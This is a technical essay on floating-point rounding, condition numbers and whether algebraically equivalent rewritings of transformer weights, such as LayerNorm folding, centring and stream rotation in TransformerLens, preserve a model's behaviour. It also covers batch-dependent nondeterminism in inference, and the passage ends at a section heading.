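# Numerical conditioning and the equivalence of rewritten networks in interpretability

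## Floating-point arithmetic, condition numbers and the parts of a transformer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network produces its answers from its weights and internal activity. Most of the networks they study are transformers, the design behind current language models. They often rewrite a transformer's weights into a more convenient form first. They may multiply the weights of one operation into the next (folding), subtract a mean from the weights (centring), or express the same vectors in other coordinates (a change of basis). Each is an equivalent rewriting, a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged in exact arithmetic. But computers round the result of nearly every operation, so the rewritten network produces slightly different numbers from the original, and occasionally a different prediction.

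In TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, the older loading function by default folds the learned weights of a model's normalization layers into the matrices that follow them. If a researcher loads a published model this way in a 16-bit number format and runs the same prompt through both it and the Hugging Face original, the logits (the scores given to each possible next token) will not match. In *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, an annotated copy of the loading code, a comment on folding reads, "This does not change the computation." A few lines later, the code prints a warning advising users to skip the processing when they work in reduced precision.

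glerzing (2023) added the warning in July 2023 as part of a code change, *Support for reduced precision*. A reviewer of the change ran the prompt " Unable" in a 16-bit format and found that TransformerLens gave " to" a 15.6% probability of being the next token, while Hugging Face gave it 17.9%. glerzing included the warning because the effect did not seem negligible, but had already attributed most of the remaining 16-bit differences to a different matrix multiplication routine. The largest gap in the thread arose with folding switched off, when TransformerLens gave " to" a probability of 0.836 on Pythia-70m, a very small model, and Hugging Face gave it 0.002. The default loader also centres the final matrix, which deliberately shifts every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A mismatch in logits can therefore come from a deliberate shift, from rounding in the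 new weights, or from code that does the same calculation differently, and a researcher cannot tell which from the logits alone.

### A function, a file and a program

Part of the trouble is that "the model" can mean three different things.

The word "model" can mean a function on real numbers that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that people usually think of models this way, and so expect a single mathematically correct output. The word can also mean a file of stored weights, which an equivalent rewriting changes while keeping the function the same. Finally, it can mean the program that reads the file and does the arithmetic on particular hardware. A proof about the function can miss a fault in this program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software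 Level* (2025) warns that idealised models and the common exchange formats hide most of the details at this level, including the number types and numerical optimisations.

A model can give different results even when its weights stay the same. *OPEN-1B* (2026) separates determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on one machine, from bitwise reproducibility, where it gives the same bits on different hardware. A program can be deterministic without being bitwise reproducible. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran language models in twelve set-ups that differed only in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (how many prompts the machine handles together). The models always took the most probable token, so there was no random sampling. Across the set-ups, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24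 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in a 16-bit format and zero in a 32-bit one. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the variation; on the larger MATH500, the 16-bit standard deviation was about one point.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to store the weights in 16 bits and do all the arithmetic in 32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that three types of GPU still computed different logits under this scheme, although the chosen tokens mostly agreed. The paper's own method, which fixes the order of the additions, made the outputs of the linear layers bit-for-bit identical on all three. Without that kind of control, the difference that rounding alone produces between two correct runs of the same model is the noise floor for any comparison between an original and a rewritten network.

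### How computers round

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant digits (the significand) and an exponent that places the point. These numbers are not evenly spaced. Nicholas Higham's textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002) gives a toy system with three binary digits, in which the numbers from 1 to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, and those from 4 to 7 are 4, 5, 6 and 7. The gaps double at each power of two, so the relative error of rounding to the nearest number stays below a fixed limit, which Higham calls the unit roundoff, u. His chapter gives u for the two longer formats below, and his post *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018) gives it for the two 16-bit formats.

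| Format | Significand bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| FP32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.55 × 10⁴ |
| BF16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

FP16 and BF16 divide their 16 bits differently between range and precision. BF16 has the range of FP32 but rounds eight times more coarsely than FP16. Both formats round 1.00012 to exactly 1.

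Error analysis rests on one rule about single operations. If a and b are floating-point numbers, op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl(...) stands for the computed value, then

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u.

Each floating-point operation returns the exact result times a factor very close to one. A long calculation therefore accumulates one such factor per step, and regrouping the steps changes the factors.

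The order in which floating-point numbers are added can change the total. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, so anything between 1 and the halfway point (about 1.0039) rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. In FP32 the two orders agree for these numbers, though not for every set of three. Thinking Machines Lab gives a more extreme example in FP64: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Shuffling one list of eight numbers 10,000 times produced 102 different totals.

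The order in which numbers are added depends on the hardware. An ordinary processor may add a list from end to end, while a GPU splits it into many pieces, adds those in parallel and then combines the partial sums in a pattern that depends on the chip. The order can also change on the same GPU, because the software splits sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying outputs of language models to this. It rejects the common explanation that parallel GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical bits every time.

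### Conditioning and stability

The damage a rounding error does depends on the computation it enters. The condition number measures this: it is the factor by which a computation can magnify a small relative error in its input. Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) defines it for a function f at an input x as

cond(f, x) = the largest possible value of (relative change in f(x)) ÷ (relative change in x), in the limit of very small changes.

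For a function f of a single number x, the relative condition number is |x f′(x) / f(x)|, which can vary greatly with the input. For the logarithm it is 1/|log x|, which is about 0.14 at x = 1,000 and about 1,000 at x = 1.001.

For a sum in which each number carries its own relative error, the condition number is the total of the absolute values divided by the absolute value of the result. It is huge when large terms cancel. In the example with 10²⁰, it is 2 × 10²¹, which explains the result. In another of Thinking Machines Lab's tests, multiplying the same row of numbers by the same matrix gave results up to 1,669 apart, depending on whether the row was processed alone or in a batch of 2,048. That difference is small relative to the products in each sum, whose absolute values total about two billion. The products cancel to leave results below two million, so the condition number is above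 1,000 throughout.

An invertible matrix T has the condition number

κ(T) = ‖T‖ ‖T⁻¹‖,

where ‖T‖ is the most that T can stretch a vector. The formula covers the worst case, in which T stretches the error as much as it can and the vector itself as little as it can. With ordinary Euclidean length, κ(T) is the largest stretch divided by the smallest. It is never below 1, and a rotation, which stretches nothing, has exactly 1. It can also be far too pessimistic. The diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10⁻¹⁰ has a condition number of 10¹⁰, yet a computer can solve equations with it almost perfectly, because each coordinate keeps its own relative accuracy. When a reader raised this example, Higham replied that condition numbers measured entry by entry deal with it.

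Forward error is the difference between the computed result and the exact one. Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, measures it for a whole network as the length of the error in the final internal vectors divided by the length of the exact vectors. Nobody has the exact vectors, so in the experiments an FP32 run stands in for them. The usual rule of thumb is

relative forward error ≈ condition number × unit roundoff.

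According to the course notes *Condition Number*, a computation loses about one digit of accuracy for every power of ten in the condition number. FP32 starts with about seven digits, so a condition number of 1,000 leaves about four. BF16 starts with two or three, so a condition number of 256 can remove all of them.

The rule assumes a sensible method of calculation, because an unstable algorithm adds large errors of its own, even to a well-conditioned problem. An ill-conditioned problem is sensitive to small changes in its input whatever method one uses. The textbook *A Theoretical Introduction to Numerical Analysis* gives the example of two nearly parallel lines, where tilting one slightly moves the point where they cross a long way.

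Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, shows how two algorithms for the same function can differ. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total. In FP16, doing this directly overflows for a score of 12, because its exponential, about 163,000, exceeds the largest FP16 number. Programmers therefore subtract the highest score from all of them first, which doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, prove that this shift at most quadruples the sensitivity to small errors.

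An equivalent rewriting changes the algorithm but not the function, so the function's sensitivity to its input stays the same. Suppose a network computes Ax, and a researcher rewrites it as (AT⁻¹)(Tx). T cancels in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds Tx before multiplying it by AT⁻¹, and if the condition number κ(T) is large, that multiplication may magnify the rounding error. The computer also has to round AT⁻¹ to store it.

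### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector of d numbers. This vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. In the standard design that Budzinskiy and colleagues analyse, a layer makes two additions:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x)), then x ← x + Feedforward(Norm(x)).

Norm is a normalization layer, which brings the vector to a standard size before a block reads it. There are two common kinds:

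LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) + b

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here g is a learned gain for each coordinate, ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, b is a learned bias that many recent models omit, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A researcher can move the gain, the bias and the subtraction of the mean into neighbouring matrices, but the division has to stay because the divisor depends on x.

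Attention is the only part that carries information between tokens. Three matrices turn each normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. For each token, the block takes the dot product of its query with its own key and with the key of each earlier token, then divides each result by the square root of the number of coordinates in the query. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the block uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and an output matrix combines their results, which the block adds to the residual stream.

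The feedforward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix. Most recent models also multiply the vector by a third matrix and use the result to scale the nonlinear function's output, coordinate by coordinate. Mixture-of-experts models hold many feedforward blocks and select a few for each token.

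The last layer's output passes through a normalization and then the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which produces the logits. A final softmax turns these into probabilities. The normalization layers, attention and every matrix multiplication involve long sums, so the order of addition can affect their results.

Researchers use three criteria to judge whether a rewritten transformer is still the same model. The algebraic view, reflected in the comments in TransformerLens' folding code, is that two networks are the same model if they compute the same function in exact arithmetic. The original-weights view is that only the published weights, run through their own code, count as the same model. Dumas (2025) wraps Hugging Face's code in *nnterp* for this reason instead of reimplementing it, and TransformerLens 3.0 now leaves the weights unchanged by default. The error-analysis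 view, which can draw on tools like those of Baek and Budzinskiy and colleagues, is that the answer depends on the size of the measured error and the network's intended use.

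## The case from algebra: a rewritten network computes the same function

On the algebraic view, a transformer's stored matrices are one of many ways to write the same function, and a researcher may choose whichever is easiest to read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its method for analyzing language models on this idea. Engineers arrange a network's weights to run quickly, and that arrangement is unlikely to be the easiest to understand. Running attention with the query and key matrices already multiplied together would be "horribly inefficient", but the product shows in one place what a head attends to.

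The view depends on identities, each of which holds only under conditions that some well-known models don't meet. The derivations below use row vectors, as TransformerLens does, so a linear layer computes xW + b. They use β for the normalization layer's bias to distinguish it from b, the bias of the linear layer that follows.

### Folding the gain and bias

Let y be the vector that LayerNorm has centred and divided by its standard deviation, before the gain g and the bias β. Multiplying y by g coordinate by coordinate is the same as multiplying it by diag(g), the matrix with g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the next layer computes

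(y diag(g) + β)W + b = y(diag(g)W) + (b + βW).

A researcher can therefore drop the gain g and bias β and use W_eff = diag(g)W and b_eff = b + βW in place of W and b. People who hold the algebraic view see little reason to treat g and W as separate objects, because the network never uses one without the other.

In a small example, x = (7, 3), g = (2, 0.5), β = (0.1, 0.3), and the next layer has a single output with weights 3 and 4 and bias 1. The mean of x is 5 and its standard deviation is 2, so y = (1, −1).

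- In the original network, the gain and bias turn y into (2.1, −0.2), and the output is 2.1 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 + 1 = 6.5.
- In the folded network, the weights are 6 and 2 and the bias is 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.5. The output is 6 − 2 + 2.5 = 6.5.

After folding a LayerNorm, TransformerLens also centres the new weights by subtracting the mean of the weights that feed each output. This doesn't change the output, because the coordinates of y always add up to zero. Here the weights 6 and 2 become 2 and −2, and the output is still 2 + 2 + 2.5 = 6.5.

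Folding is exact as long as every matrix that takes the normalized vector as input absorbs the gain. In an attention block, these are the query, key and value matrices of every head. The last normalization folds into the unembedding. If a model uses one stored matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the program has to make a separate copy first. Some models also lack bias terms into which the normalization's bias β can be folded. GPT-Neo's queries, keys and values have no biases, for example, so TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module creates biases of zero and adds βW to them.

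TransformerLens does not fold mixture-of-experts models at all, although the algebra would allow it. In the usual design, the router that picks the experts and the experts all begin by multiplying the normalized vector by a matrix, which could absorb the gain.

The division by the standard deviation remains. Elhage and colleagues contrast it with batch normalization, which uses a fixed mean and variance after training and so can be folded completely into the weights. LayerNorm's divisor is a single number for each vector, so it passes through later matrix multiplications unchanged, and they treat it as a variable weight on each route through the network. As a result, they can't easily compare routes that pass through different sets of layers.

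In one case, a researcher can remove even the normalization's division. If a model keeps position information out of the residual stream, the first attention layer receives only token embeddings, so the researcher can normalize each vocabulary entry's embedding once, in advance. This doesn't work for GPT-2, which adds a position vector to the stream before the first layer.

### Centring the matrices that write to the stream

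Every matrix whose output goes into the residual stream can lose its mean as well. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, derive this from the centring matrix

C = I − (1/d)𝟏ᵀ𝟏,

where 𝟏 is the row vector of d ones. Multiplying a vector by C subtracts its mean from every coordinate. Doing so twice has the same effect as doing it once, so CC = C. LayerNorm begins by multiplying the stream by C. If the embedding, the attention outputs and the feedforward outputs have all gone through C already, LayerNorm's own subtraction finds nothing left to remove. The researcher can therefore replace each writing matrix W with WC and each writing bias b with bC.

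In the example, centring turns the stream vector (7, 3) into (2, −2), and LayerNorm gives (1, −1) for both.

The identity is false for RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm divides (7, 3) by about 5.39 to give (1.30, 0.56), but it turns the centred vector (2, −2) into (1, −1). Centring the reading weights fails for the same reason. Before the bias is added, the RMSNorm output for (7, 3) gives 8.91 with the folded weights 6 and 2, but 1.49 with the centred weights 2 and −2. TransformerLens's instructions are therefore to switch off centring when folding an RMSNorm, and also to switch off bias folding, because RMSNorm has no bias. Llama and Mistral models use RMSNorm, so this case is common.

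The small constant ε makes no difference to any of this, although Yamagiwa and colleagues leave it out of their derivation. The gain acts after the division, and centring leaves the variance as it was. Rescaling the stream is another matter. Suppose a researcher multiplies everything that writes to the stream by c, expecting the normalization to divide c out again. Then

cx / √(c² variance(x) + ε) = x / √(variance(x) + ε/c²)

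for a vector x with mean zero. The rewritten network behaves like the original with a different ε. For (2, −2), with ε at a typical 10⁻⁵ and c = 0.01, the normalized vector shrinks from (1, −1) to about (0.988, −0.988). That is a change of 1.2%, three times the unit roundoff of BF16, and no amount of extra precision will remove it. Multiplying ε by c² as well restores the original function.

### Centring the unembedding

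Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output of softmax, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Subtracting the mean of each row of the unembedding matrix from that row (with one column per vocabulary token) lowers every logit at a position by the average logit at that position, so the output probabilities stay the same.

The probabilities stay the same, but the shift in the logits varies by position because the average logit depends on the stream vector. A researcher who tracks one token's raw logit across several prompts can therefore see it rise in the original network and fall in the rewritten one, even with no rounding. The difference between two tokens' logits at the same position is the same in both networks.

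Some models squash their logits before the softmax with a softcap, which replaces each logit z by s · tanh(z/s) for some limit s. The squashing is stronger for larger logits, so a constant added to every logit no longer cancels in the softmax. With s = 30, logits of 30 and 27 become 22.8 and 21.5, which makes the first token about four times as likely as the second. Subtracting 20 from both logits before applying the softcap changes the results to 9.6 and 6.9, which makes the first token about sixteen times as likely. It remains the more likely token because tanh preserves order. If a model has a softcap, TransformerLens prints a warning and leaves the unembedding uncentred.

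### Moving the value biases

The value vectors that an attention head averages all include the same bias b_V. If the head gives token j the weight a_j, its output is

Σ a_j (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O = Σ a_j x_j W_V W_O + (Σ a_j) b_V W_O.

The weights a_j add up to one, so the last term is just b_V W_O, whatever the head attends to. A researcher can set b_V to zero and add b_V W_O to the output bias of the layer. TransformerLens adds up these terms over all the heads:

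b_O,new = b_O + Σ_h b_V,h W_O,h.

The layer's output stays the same, though each head's output changes. The identity holds only if the attention weights sum to exactly one. It would fail in a design that adds an extra term to the softmax's denominator to let a head attend to nothing, because the weights on the real tokens would then sum to less than one.

### Regrouping queries with keys and values with outputs

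A head's attention score for a query at token m and a key at token n, before scaling, is

(x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ = x_m (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_nᵀ.

The attention score depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. As the previous derivation shows, the head's output likewise depends on W_V and W_O only through W_V W_O. Elhage and colleagues therefore study these two products, the first of which determines where a head attends and the second what it copies. They treat queries, keys and values as arbitrary intermediate steps. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 coordinates and each head has 64. Multiplying W_Q by W_Kᵀ replaces 98,304 stored numbers with 589,824, which is why nobody runs a model this way and why Elhage and colleagues advise keeping the product in factored form.

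Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that, for a whole attention block, nothing but these products matters. Their theorem covers attention without biases or position encodings. Two blocks with the same number of heads compute the same function on every input if and only if, after reordering the heads, one turns into the other by

W_Q → W_Q Mᵀ, W_K → W_K M⁻¹, W_V → W_V N, W_O → N⁻¹ W_O,

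where each head has its own invertible matrices M and N. The theorem assumes that the products have the highest rank their sizes allow and that no two heads have the same query-key product. Two heads with the same query-key product would attend identically, and one could hand over part of its value-output product to the other without changing their sum.

The best evidence for the algebraic view is how much the weights can change without affecting the function. In GPT-2 small, each M and each N has 4,096 entries, and there are 144 heads, so a researcher could move the weights in almost 1.18 million independent directions without changing the function. (GPT-2 has biases, but they can change along with the matrices, and Yamagiwa and colleagues confirmed that all of its attention matrices have full rank.) Training settled on one point in this family, and no experiment on the function alone could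 identify which one. However, the theorem holds for any invertible M, including those with condition numbers so large that a computer would make large rounding errors.

An optional TransformerLens setting picks a tidier pair of matrices from this family. It takes the singular value decomposition of W_V W_O, which splits the product into a matrix with orthogonal columns, a list of scale factors and a matrix with orthogonal rows. The new W_V is the first matrix multiplied by the scale factors, and the new W_O is the last matrix. The new W_O preserves lengths, so the head's averaged value vector is as long as the head's contribution to the residual stream. For queries and keys, the setting multiplies each side by the square roots of the scale factors.

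Biases complicate the query-key product. TransformerLens handles them by appending a constant 1 to each input vector, so that the biases become an extra row of each matrix. Elhage and colleagues had used the same trick to justify leaving biases out of their equations. The key bias has no effect in this setting, because it adds the same amount to a query's score with every key, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

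Rotary position encodings, which most recent models use, get in the way of the query-key product. They turn each query and key through angles that depend on its position. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, writes out the matrix: for position m it is a row of 2 × 2 rotations along the diagonal, the i-th of which turns one pair of coordinates by the angle mθ_i. The score becomes

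x_m W_Q R_{n−m} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

where the rotation R_{n−m} depends on the distance between the two tokens. Instead of one query-key product there is a different one for each distance. Elhage and colleagues avoided what they called "distorted QK matrices" by choosing another position method for their own models, and a later research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread acknowledges that its plain formula for attention scores doesn't quite hold under rotary encodings.

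Rotary encodings also remove most of the freedom in M. M must now cancel across every R_{n−m}, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 64 coordinates and 32 different angles, this reduces the free numbers in M from 4,096 to 64. The key bias matters again because its contribution now varies with distance. The value-output product is unaffected because rotary encodings don't change the values. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* describes a way to keep one fixed query-key matrix despite the biases and the rotation.

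Some models also normalize each query and key before taking the dot product, which TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/rms_norm.py* (2026) allows for. The score then has two divisors that depend on the input, and the regrouped matrix gives only part of the score.

Even the position method that Elhage and colleagues chose complicates folding. It adds a position vector p to the normalized vector just before the query and key matrices. If a researcher folds the gain into W_Q, the gain also multiplies p, which doesn't happen in the original network. TransformerLens turns off folding for the Shortformer models that use this method. A researcher could still fold the gain by keeping the original pW_Q as a separate term for each position.

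### Rotating the stream

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no preferred coordinates. Rotate every matrix that writes to it, apply the opposite rotation to every matrix that reads from it, and the model behaves as before. In symbols, for a rotation Q,

W_write → W_write Q, W_read → Qᵀ W_read, and QQᵀ = I.

Their main text leaves normalization out, and normalization decides whether this is true. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, give the condition for RMSNorm. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so dividing by the root mean square gives the same result before and after it, and ε does no harm either. But the gain has to be out of the way first. A quarter turn in two dimensions swaps the coordinates (and flips one sign), so a gain of 2 meant for the first coordinate would then multiply the second. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore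 fold the gain into the next matrix before they rotate anything:

W_K → Qᵀ diag(g) W_K,

and likewise for the other reading matrices.

LayerNorm needs an extra step before the rotation because its mean subtraction removes the component along the all-ones direction, which a rotation generally moves. If the researcher first centres all the writing matrices, the mean is always zero, so LayerNorm is equivalent to RMSNorm and the rotation is exact.

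Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream for compression rather than interpretability. A few coordinates in the stream are usually far larger than the rest, which makes it hard to store the vectors in 4 bits, and a suitable rotation spreads the large values out. They found other places where they couldn't simply build a rotation into the existing weights. Inside the feedforward block, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so they can't carry a rotation from one side of it to the other. They instead apply an extra rotation after the function while the model runs, and cancel it in the next matrix. The rotary encoding prevents them from building the rotation of queries and keys into W_Q and W_K, so they also rotate those vectors while the model runs, after the encoding. They state that the new weights leave the output unchanged "assuming sufficient precision".

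### Models that normalize after the block

All the identities involving normalization assume that each block normalizes what it reads, as in x + Block(Norm(x)). OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes what each block writes instead:

x ← x + Norm(Block(x)).

The gain can't be folded into a later matrix, because its output goes straight into the stream. It can't be folded back into the block's last matrix either, because that would change the length by which Norm divides. The blocks read the stream without normalizing it, so its mean affects them, and centring the matrices that write to the stream would change the function. Rotating the stream would also take more than a change of weights, because the rotation would have to be applied after the gain, where the network has no matrix.

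Older models such as BERT compute x ← Norm(x + Block(x)), so the norm's gain applies to both the next block's input and the skip connection around that block. Folding the gain into the next block's matrices would remove it from the skip connection. When TransformerLens loads OLMo 2, it disables both folding and the centring of matrices that write to the residual stream, with a warning for each.

The table lists the library's five processing flags. The older loader turned on the first four by default, while the current one applies them only when the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. The fifth is off by default.

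| Flag | Rewriting | Condition for exactness | What changes even so |
|---|---|---|---|
| fold_ln | Folds the gain and bias into the next matrices | Only matrices read the normalized vector | Weights and normalized vectors |
| center_writing_weights | Centres everything that writes to the stream | LayerNorm comes before every read | The mean of the stream |
| center_unembed | Centres the unembedding | Softmax follows directly, with no softcap | Raw logits |
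| fold_value_biases | Moves value biases into the output bias | Attention weights add up to one | Outputs of single heads |
| refactor_factored_attn_matrices | Refactors the query-key and value-output products | Nothing acts between the two matrices | Queries, keys and values |

### Mismatches that are not rounding errors

Some differences between a rewritten model and its original don't come from floating-point arithmetic. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* advises users who want the same logits as Hugging Face to leave the processing off, on the grounds that folding changes the weights. Folding does change them, but on its own it should reproduce the logits up to rounding. The large, deliberate difference comes from centring the unembedding. A researcher can remove it by comparing log-probabilities, or by subtracting the mean logit at each position from both sets of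 logits.

Other mismatches come from different conventions. By default, TransformerLens puts a beginning-of-sequence token before each prompt, even for most models trained without one, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. A researcher who passes the same text to TransformerLens and Hugging Face may therefore be giving them different inputs. Gemma models multiply their token embeddings by a constant, which Hugging Face's embedding code already does. The TransformerLens project warns contributors that adding the scaling themselves would apply it twice.

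Researchers can also get the algebra wrong, as Elhage and colleagues did in a paper they later corrected. Their library reordered long chains of matrix products to save time. This doesn't change the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), because tr(AB) = tr(BA), and a similar rule holds for eigenvalues. But the library also reordered products when computing the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which reordering can change. As a result, one diagram was wrong, and the two-layer model it described had more connections between attention heads than the paper had reported.

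Higher precision can distinguish these cases from rounding. FP64's unit roundoff is about 540 million times smaller than FP32's, so if a researcher does both the rewriting and the run in FP64, a mismatch caused by rounding should shrink by roughly that factor, while one caused by a softcap, a misplaced gain or an extra token will stay the same size.

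## The case for studying the original weights

TransformerLens used to run its own transformer code and copy each published model's weights into it. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, instead uses Hugging Face's code for each model and attaches its measuring points to that. An adapter for each architecture identifies which parts of the code are the attention blocks, the normalization layers and so on. The weights stay as published unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`.

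In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) gives two reasons for the redesign. Adding models was the "single biggest pain point" of earlier versions, because contributors had to fit every new architecture into one shared implementation. Any divergence between that implementation and Hugging Face's was also "a latent source of bugs". The library supported about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, and version 3.0 supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

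Both reasons are objections to reimplementing a model. Neither involves rounding, and Larson doesn't say why folding became optional. The library could have wrapped Hugging Face's code and still folded the weights by default. Apart from the old warning about 16-bit formats, its documentation comes closest to a rounding argument in its advice on mixture-of-experts models. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* advises users of these models to skip the processing or choose a more precise format, because a small error can send a token to a different expert.

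### Wrapping a model instead of copying it

*NNsight*, another interpretability library, also leaves the model's code in place. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes how a researcher loads a model from Hugging Face and writes ordinary PyTorch operations that read or change its internal values while it runs. The experiment is separate from the model's implementation, so the same code can run on a remote server. Dumas's nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight. It gives the parts of each model standard names without changing the weights, so the same experiment works on GPT-2 and Llama.

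Wrapping can cause bugs of its own. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a single tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing one. Code that took the first item of the tuple would instead take the first prompt in the batch, without raising an error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. nnterp's automatic checks, which run whenever a user loads a model, caught the change on the first day.

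The adapters can be wrong too. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the mistakes that contributors make most often, including the wrong rotary settings, a missing softcap and the wrong ε in RMSNorm. People make the same kinds of mistakes when they reimplement a model, though writing an adapter gives them fewer chances to do so.

Some measurements require a change in the arithmetic. Fast attention routines never store the full table of attention weights, so nnterp users who want to see those weights must switch to a slower routine. The model keeps its original weights, but the program differs from the one most people run.

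### Testing the computation that people use

The best argument for studying the original weights is that the findings apply directly to the released model. Suppose a researcher finds that one attention head in a folded copy of a model causes it to refuse a certain request. To conclude the same about the released model, they must also show that the two behave alike, which is false if the model has a softcap that someone overlooked or if the loading code adds an extra token to the prompt. And if a company runs its model in BF16, BF16 rounding is part of the system its customers use, so a finding about the function on real numbers might not hold for that system.

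However, this argument implies that researchers need the original program as well as the original weights. Companies usually serve models with specialised software such as vLLM or SGLang, which handles many users' requests together and does the arithmetic differently from Hugging Face's code. In the vLLM forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user ran the same BF16 weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in both vLLM and Hugging Face. vLLM gave the token " not" a probability of 0.512, and Hugging Face gave it 0.548.

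The user then took the logits from inside vLLM and applied the final softmax in the same way as for Hugging Face. For " not" this gave 0.548, matching Hugging Face, so the gap for that token came from the last step. Over all the tokens in the test, the change only reduced the average relative error in the log-probabilities from 5.1% to 4.1%, so most of the difference came from earlier in the network. Even a researcher who studies the raw weights in Hugging Face's code is therefore studying a slightly different computation from the one vLLM's users get.

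### How batch size changes the sums

Even within one program, the original model can produce different numbers at different batch sizes, because the order of addition changes. The order depends on the kernel, the small program that a GPU runs for each operation. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a GPU with two cores. If the row is alone, the kernel gives each core half of it and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core can take whole rows, and the kernel adds each row from left to right.

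With a = 1 and b = c = d = 0.003 in BF16, the row gives 1.0078125 on its own and exactly 1 in the batch of four. Real kernels usually keep running totals in FP32 and round to BF16 at the end, so most results agree and a few differ by one BF16 step.

Thinking Machines Lab traces the effect through the three operations in a transformer that involve long sums:

- **Normalization** adds up the squares of a token's coordinates. With many tokens, each core handles whole tokens. With few, the kernel may split one token's sum across several cores.
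- **Matrix multiplication** divides the output into tiles. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a GPU busy, so the kernel may split each dot product as well. Small batches may also call for different hardware instructions, which can add in a different order internally.
- **Attention** sums over all the earlier tokens. When a model is generating text, each prompt has only one new query at a time, so the kernel often splits the earlier tokens among the cores. The number of pieces can depend on how busy the GPU is.

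Attention's numerical result also depends on how the software stores earlier tokens. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 and has 80 tokens in its cache and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes three blocks for the first and two for the second, while handling all 128 tokens together takes four, which groups the sums differently.

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this matters by giving Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model generated 1,000 tokens each time, always taking the most probable one. The runs produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

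The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, this meant fixing the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 earlier tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. All 1,000 completions were then identical. Since the weights and the prompt hadn't changed, the order of addition must have caused all the variation.

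### The price of identical bits

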